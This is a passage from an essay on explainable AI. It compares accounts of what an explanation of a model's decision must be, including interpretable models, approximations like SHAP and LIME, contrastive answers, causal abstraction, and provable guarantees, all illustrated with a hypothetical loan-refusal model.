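They also consider a compromise in which experts check the explanations before users see them, but argue that an expert who endorses an unfaithful explanation only makes misinformation more convincing. They also doubt that better technology would be enough, and cite a system called Kuro that was 90 percent accurate but engaged only 10 percent of its users. They would rather have experts test and certify a model's outputs. They compare this to the way doctors have safely used the painkiller acetaminophen for decades without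 fully understanding how it works.

The analogy suits a system that will be used only under the conditions in which experts tested it. But Afroogh and colleagues themselves describe sepsis models that had learned to detect patterns in hospital workflow instead of the disease. Such a model could pass every test at the hospital that supplied its training data and fail at another with different routines. Testing it at other hospitals might expose the failure, but to find the cause, experts would need the methods that Afroogh and colleagues moved out of XAI.

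## What an explanation must be: the competing accounts

Afroogh and colleagues judged XAI by one idea of what an explanation must do. Other researchers start from different ideas, and some would reject an explanation that others accept. A small example helps to compare these ideas. A lender's model receives three facts about each applicant: whether her debt is high, whether her job is new, and whether she has missed a payment. It refuses anyone with high debt who also has a new job or a missed payment, and accepts everyone else. One applicant has all three problems, so the model refuses her. Suppose for now that the model is a neural network and nobody has worked out its rule.

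### A readable model or a good approximation

Rudin argues that the lender should replace the network with a readable model, because a post hoc explanation that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong. If an explanation agrees with the network 90 percent of the time, the applicant can't tell whether her case is in the other 10 percent. Rudin concludes that the applicant then has no good reason to trust either the explanation or the network.

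Rudin also argues that a separate explanation gives developers two models to debug instead of one, and that complicated models make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if staff enter 1 percent of them wrongly, about 73 percent of forms contain at least one mistake. A readable model also lets people see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin thinks many may not know this.

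She argues that readable models need not be less accurate, and cites her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. This is only one project, but comparisons on a fixed dataset miss this benefit.

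Her argument is strong for the loan, where one short rule is enough, but weaker where nobody knows how to build a readable alternative. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, acknowledge that there is no known way to make large language models interpretable by design, so post hoc methods are often the only tools available. Rudin can reply that a lender doesn't need a language model. She has never come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, though she accepts that one may exist.

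The main philosophical reply comes from Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. He breaks the objection into steps. A post hoc explanation computes a different function from the original model, and it sometimes gives a different answer. The critics infer that it probably provides little understanding. Fleisher accepts the premises but rejects the inference, because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same two faults. His main example is the ideal gas law:

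PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law falsely assumes that molecules never interact, and its predictions are only approximate. Yet a student who learns it better understands why a sealed can bursts in a fire.

Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. According to Fleisher, they make a model simple enough to grasp, mark factors that make no important difference, and isolate one causal pattern among many. He thinks LIME uses idealisations in the same way. When LIME greys out most of a photograph, it represents those regions as having no influence. This is usually false, but it shows the user that those regions hardly mattered.

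Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that a falsehood alone does not disqualify an explanation, but asks when a falsehood is harmless. In 2021, a Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution in which deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while those from farms travelled much further. The limit on roads saved computation but put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped it. Under the theory Sullivan applies, an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law meets this standard at low pressure, because adding terms for the interactions between molecules hardly changes the answer. Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods often fail to meet it. She also cites tests from 2019 in which the best feature-importance method only approached 85 percent agreement with the black box, below the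 90 percent in Rudin's example.

In the loan example, SHAP gives a misleading picture of how much the applicant's new job mattered. If all eight combinations of the three facts are equally common, the model refuses 37.5 percent of applicants. SHAP divides the other 62.5 points into about 46 for high debt and 8 each for the new job and the missed payment. A steadier job would not have changed the decision, because her missed payment was enough to keep her refused, but the applicant might infer from the 8 points that it would have helped a little.

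Physicists also know that the gas law fails at high pressure, and they have other laws for that case. Users of LIME seldom know where its approximations fail or what to use instead. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that in general people can find where a post hoc explanation departs from the model only by testing more cases. Fleisher's reply therefore refutes the claim that an approximation can never explain a model, but someone still has to test whether a particular one does.

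### Explanations as answers to someone's question

In 2019, Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and they don't expect to hear every cause. An investigator explaining a house fire mentions the faulty wiring but not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. People also adapt an explanation to the listener and leave out what she already knows.

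On this account, the right answer to the applicant's question depends on whom she compares herself with, even though the model and the refusal stay the same. Suppose she asks why the lender refused her but accepted her sister, who has just as much debt but a steady job and no missed payments. The answer is the applicant's job and missed payment. If she asks the same about a colleague who has a new job and a missed payment but little debt, the answer is her debt. A SHAP chart doesn't answer either question, because it compares her with an average applicant rather than with her sister or colleague.

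*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) gives a similar account of explanation. An analyst interprets evidence about the data, the model and its output, then chooses what to tell the recipient. The recipient may interpret this differently from what the analyst intended, so giving her true information doesn't guarantee that she understands the decision.

The main objection is that an explanation can satisfy people and still be false. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. They also note that people may say they chose a seat for its comfort or the lighting when the real cause is which hand they favour. If ordinary human explanations can be this unreliable, a system that imitates them well may be no more reliable.

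Miller's supporters can reply that establishing what is true of the model and selecting what to tell the applicant are separate steps. A lender can first test which facts affect the model's decision, then choose among them according to what the applicant asked. Zhong similarly holds that a claim about the model may need causal evidence, and that whoever communicates it must still make it intelligible to the recipient. Both answers to the applicant pass the lender's test, because the model would have accepted her with low debt, or with a steady job and no missed payment.

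Some uses may not need a true account of the computation. Sheh and Monteath suggest that a service robot could give the explanation its user finds easiest to accept, as long as it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. They want accident investigators and regulators to have explanations drawn from the process that made the decision, but warn that users may be unable to tell these from explanations that merely fit the behaviour. A loan applicant who wants to contest a refusal is therefore poorly placed to judge the lender's explanation.

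### What would happen under intervention

Fleisher relies on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X while holding other causes of Y fixed would change Y in a range of circumstances. If an explanation has to be causal, it must include what would happen if somebody changed something, so observing that most refused applicants have new jobs isn't enough. Afroogh and colleagues argue that scores based only on association can suggest hypotheses, but stronger explanatory claims need evidence of causal structure.

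Models are unusually easy to study this way. A researcher can change one entry on an application and run the model again, but nobody can change a person's employment history and leave the rest of her life as it was. However, changing the inputs doesn't reveal the steps between input and output. Suppose a second lender gives two points for high debt, one for a new job and one for a missed payment, and refuses anyone with three points or more. It makes the same decision as the first lender in all eight possible cases, so no experiment on the inputs could distinguish them, even though the first applies a rule and the second adds up points.

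Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, in the narrow technical sense of the term, want to know which of these the network does. In 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues used a precise standard for such claims, called causal abstraction. It compares a network N with a simple causal model H. H is an abstraction of N if there is a translation τ from the network's states to the states of H such that

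τ(Nᵢ(x)) = Hⱼ(τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention i that the researchers consider. Nᵢ(x) is the network's state when it runs on x with the intervention, and j is the matching intervention on H. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the input and then changing the simple model.

For the first lender, H might have one intermediate variable, "unsettled", which is true if the applicant has a new job or a missed payment. H refuses anyone who is unsettled and has high debt. To test whether a group of neurons represents this variable, researchers could run the network on the applicant but overwrite those neurons with their values from her sister's application. Her sister isn't unsettled, so H predicts that the network will now accept the applicant. If they instead copy the values from someone with a steady job but a missed payment,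 H predicts a refusal. This is activation patching in which H predicts the result of every patch, and the network has to match every prediction.

The result depends on the level of description. An H that contains only the inputs and the decision passes for both lenders, although it describes no steps. An exact copy of the network passes too, but nobody could follow it. Sheh and Monteath similarly say that, for an ordinary program, a record of the computer's memory at every instruction would be a true explanation that no one could use.

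More than one description may also fit between these extremes. Suppose the second lender's network first adds the points for job and payment, giving a total of 0, 1 or 2. If researchers translate 0 as "settled" and both 1 and 2 as "unsettled", the first lender's rule is a correct abstraction of the points system. But if the network adds the debt and job points first, none of its running totals corresponds to "unsettled", and the rule fails as an account of the steps even though every decision is the same.

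In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a task that the models could not do.

One reply is to allow only simple translations, for example by requiring each variable to correspond to a direction in the network's activations. This excludes many spurious matches, but it assumes that networks represent variables this way, and researchers have found exceptions. Another is to choose the level according to what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to change how the network treats missed payments needs to know where it uses them, but the applicant doesn't, because both lenders would treat her the same way whatever she changed.

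### Explanations that guarantee the prediction

Some computer scientists want an explanation to be a proof. In 2019, Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva proposed a general way to compute such explanations, which they call abductive. They are the guaranteeing sets that Huang and Marques-Silva used to judge Shapley values. In symbols, a set S of the input's feature values guarantees the output if

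f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z that has the same values as x on S

The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee. A program can find such a set for the refused applicant by starting with all three facts and trying to drop each in turn.

| Fact the program tries to drop | Facts still fixed | Could the model accept someone with these facts? | Result |
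|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | new job, missed payment | yes, if her debt is low | keep high debt |
| New job | high debt, missed payment | no | drop new job |
| Missed payment | high debt | yes, with a steady job and no missed payment | keep missed payment |

The explanation is high debt and a missed payment. A program that tried to drop the missed payment before the job would have found high debt and a new job instead. Both explanations are correct, and each guarantees the decision. To reverse it, the applicant has to either reduce her debt, which appears in both explanations, or change both her job status and her payment record.

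This kind of explanation partly answers Rudin. The statement that the model refuses everyone with high debt and a missed payment is true without exception, but it isn't the whole model, because it doesn't cover people without a missed payment. It is faithful to the model's decisions but not to its steps, since it is equally true of the lender that adds up points. It also doesn't require choosing an average applicant or a neighbourhood, choices that change the results of SHAP and LIME.

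The main objection is the computing time. The program needs only one check per feature, but each check must cover every possible combination of values for the features left free. With three yes-or-no facts, there are at most a few cases. A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶. Solvers, which are programs for such problems, can rule out many cases at once. But Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for a common type of neural network, deciding whether an exception exists is NP-complete. With every known method for such problems, computing time grows exponentially in the worst case. Decision trees are much easier, because a program only has to check whether any leaf with a different outcome is still reachable.

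For a large language model, there are far too many cases to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, fixing ten words of a 100-word prompt leaves about 10⁴²³ ways to fill in the rest. Even unlimited computing power might not produce a useful explanation. Some of those prompts would instruct the model to give a different answer, so the smallest set of words that guarantees the original answer could be nearly the whole prompt.

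Researchers can weaken the requirement by considering only realistic inputs or small changes, or by accepting a set of features that fixes the output in, say, 95 percent of cases. This makes explanations shorter and sometimes easier to find. But someone then has to decide which inputs are realistic and how small a change must be, and an explanation that is wrong 5 percent of the time is open to Rudin's original complaint.

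### Doubts about the goal itself

Zachary Lipton argued in 2016 that "interpretability" has no single meaning. A model might be interpretable because a person could work through it by hand, because each of its parts has a clear meaning, or because it comes with helpful explanations afterwards. A model can have one of these properties without the others, just as a loan officer can give reasons for a refusal even though nobody can work through her brain by hand. Lipton also questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, since a linear model with three inputs is easy to read but one with thousands of heavily processed inputs isn't.

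Several philosophers reply that the meanings have understanding in common. Fleisher calls a model interpretable to a person if she can understand it well enough, so the same model may be interpretable to its developer but not to an applicant. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that methods of explanation lack a well-defined goal until researchers say what it means to understand a model. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose defining understanding by a person's abilities. A lender could test the applicant's understanding by asking her whether the model would accept her if she paid off her debt, or if only her job were different. Her answers would be better evidence than her saying that she understood the letter. How well she needs to understand the model still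 depends on what she wants to do, so this reply makes Lipton's ambiguity easier to manage but doesn't remove it.

Maya Krishnan raised a more basic doubt in 2020, arguing that interpretability is often unnecessary for its stated aims, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, because they can be achieved in other ways. A lender can check its predictions against actual defaults and compare refusal rates across groups without explaining any decision. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly argues that opacity in medical models is a problem only in so far as it undermines particular purposes. The two he names are making sure that a model works beyond its training data and helping doctors and machines make good decisions together. He examines XAI alongside two rivals, reliabilism and models that are interpretable by design. Reliabilists hold that a system can deserve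 trust because it reliably gives correct results, whether or not anyone can explain them.

These arguments are strong when an explanation is only a means to accuracy or fairness, but weaker when a person has a claim to the reason itself. Fleisher says that somebody who loses a loan, a job or her freedom is owed a justification that states what drove the decision. Statistics on the lender's other applicants can't provide that justification, and she can't learn from them what to change before she applies again.

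### Asking each paper to state its purpose

Moshkovitz and colleagues ask researchers to state what they are explaining, to whom and for what use, and to make claims that an experiment could refute. They don't choose one account for every case. They consider faithfulness usually necessary but not sufficient. A counterfactual showing that an applicant would have succeeded if younger may describe the model perfectly and still be useless. A heatmap may correctly mark a lesion that a radiologist has already found without helping her decide what to do about it.

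They turn this into a checklist of five questions. The table applies the checklist to a hypothetical paper on letters that tell refused applicants what to change.

| What the checklist asks | How the paper could satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Is the goal precisely defined? | Find the smallest change within the applicant's power that would lead to acceptance |
| Could an experiment refute the claim? | Make the change on the application and run the model again |
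| Does the paper test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal? | Count how often the recommended changes fail to reverse the decision |
| Is there a concrete use? | Help applicants decide what to do before they reapply |
| Did people test the explanation in its intended setting? | Compare what applicants do with and without the letter |

A paper that promised only to increase trust would fail the question about use. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that perhaps no single paper meets all five requirements, but they give examples of earlier work that meets each requirement separately. When a test with people is too expensive, they would allow an automatic measure if researchers have shown that it predicts how well people do the task. They treat the idea that a property such as stability helps as a hypothesis, because stability may matter to an auditor but not to a developer looking for a bug.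 They want researchers to specify who can act on an explanation and how, since a developer may be able to retrain a model, while a doctor can perhaps only demand that it obey a safety limit.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider two objections besides the comparison with how deep learning developed. The first is that many current methods are so misleading that researchers should discard them and try others rather than waste effort building theory on them. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests that would also apply to future methods, not theorems about existing ones. The second objection is that new methods can help practitioners immediately, even without rigorous support. Their own survey gives this some support, since most respondents found the methods helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that firmer foundations would bring larger and more lasting gains, and that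 they aren't asking anyone to stop developing methods.

The checklist doesn't settle whose purpose should count. A lender may want a letter that meets its legal duty and discourages complaints, while the applicant wants grounds to complain. Both can define their goals precisely and test them. The checklist also has a limited scope, because Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that claim to be useful to particular people, not research on model internals for scientific understanding.

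### The refused loan under each account

The accounts would give the applicant quite different things:

| Account | What she might receive |
|---|---|
| Interpretable model | "We refuse anyone with high debt and either a new job or a missed payment." |
| Approximation | "Your debt counted most. Your job and missed payment counted a little." |
| Answer to her question | "Unlike your sister, you have a new job and a missed payment." |
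| Causal mechanism | "The model combines your job and payment record into one factor, then combines that with your debt." |
| Guarantee | "High debt and a missed payment are enough for a refusal, whatever your job." |
| Scepticism | Evidence that the lender's decisions are accurate and fair overall |
| Stated purpose | "To be accepted next time, reduce your debt." |

The quoted statements are about the model, so she can't learn from them whether people with new jobs really default more often. The lender's data might come from a recession in which recent recruits lost their jobs first. Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations of how a model uses its inputs from explanations that also cover how it learned to do so from its training data, and they think researchers have largely neglected the second kind. To find out whether the model is right about borrowers, she would need the second kind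 of explanation, along with evidence about borrowers that she can't get by studying the model.

The accounts also differ on whether an explanation has to describe the computation or only help a person. If the lender switched to the points system, it would have to rewrite the statement of the rule and might have to rewrite the statement about the mechanism, but the comparison with her sister, the guarantee and the advice could stay as they are. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning process, so by their definition the lender's old rule would no longer be a faithful explanation, even though it still predicted every decision. The dispute over attention weights was partly about the same question.

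The choice between an approximation and a guarantee depends largely on the model. If the lender's model uses only three facts about each applicant, the lender can easily publish the whole rule and give guarantees. If it asked a large language model to judge applicants from their bank statements, current methods would not let it publish the whole rule or give guarantees. It would have to test an approximation on many applications and tell people how often it fails, or go back to a simpler model. Rudin would choose the simpler model, and the lender could measure any loss of accuracy by comparing the two models on the same past loans.
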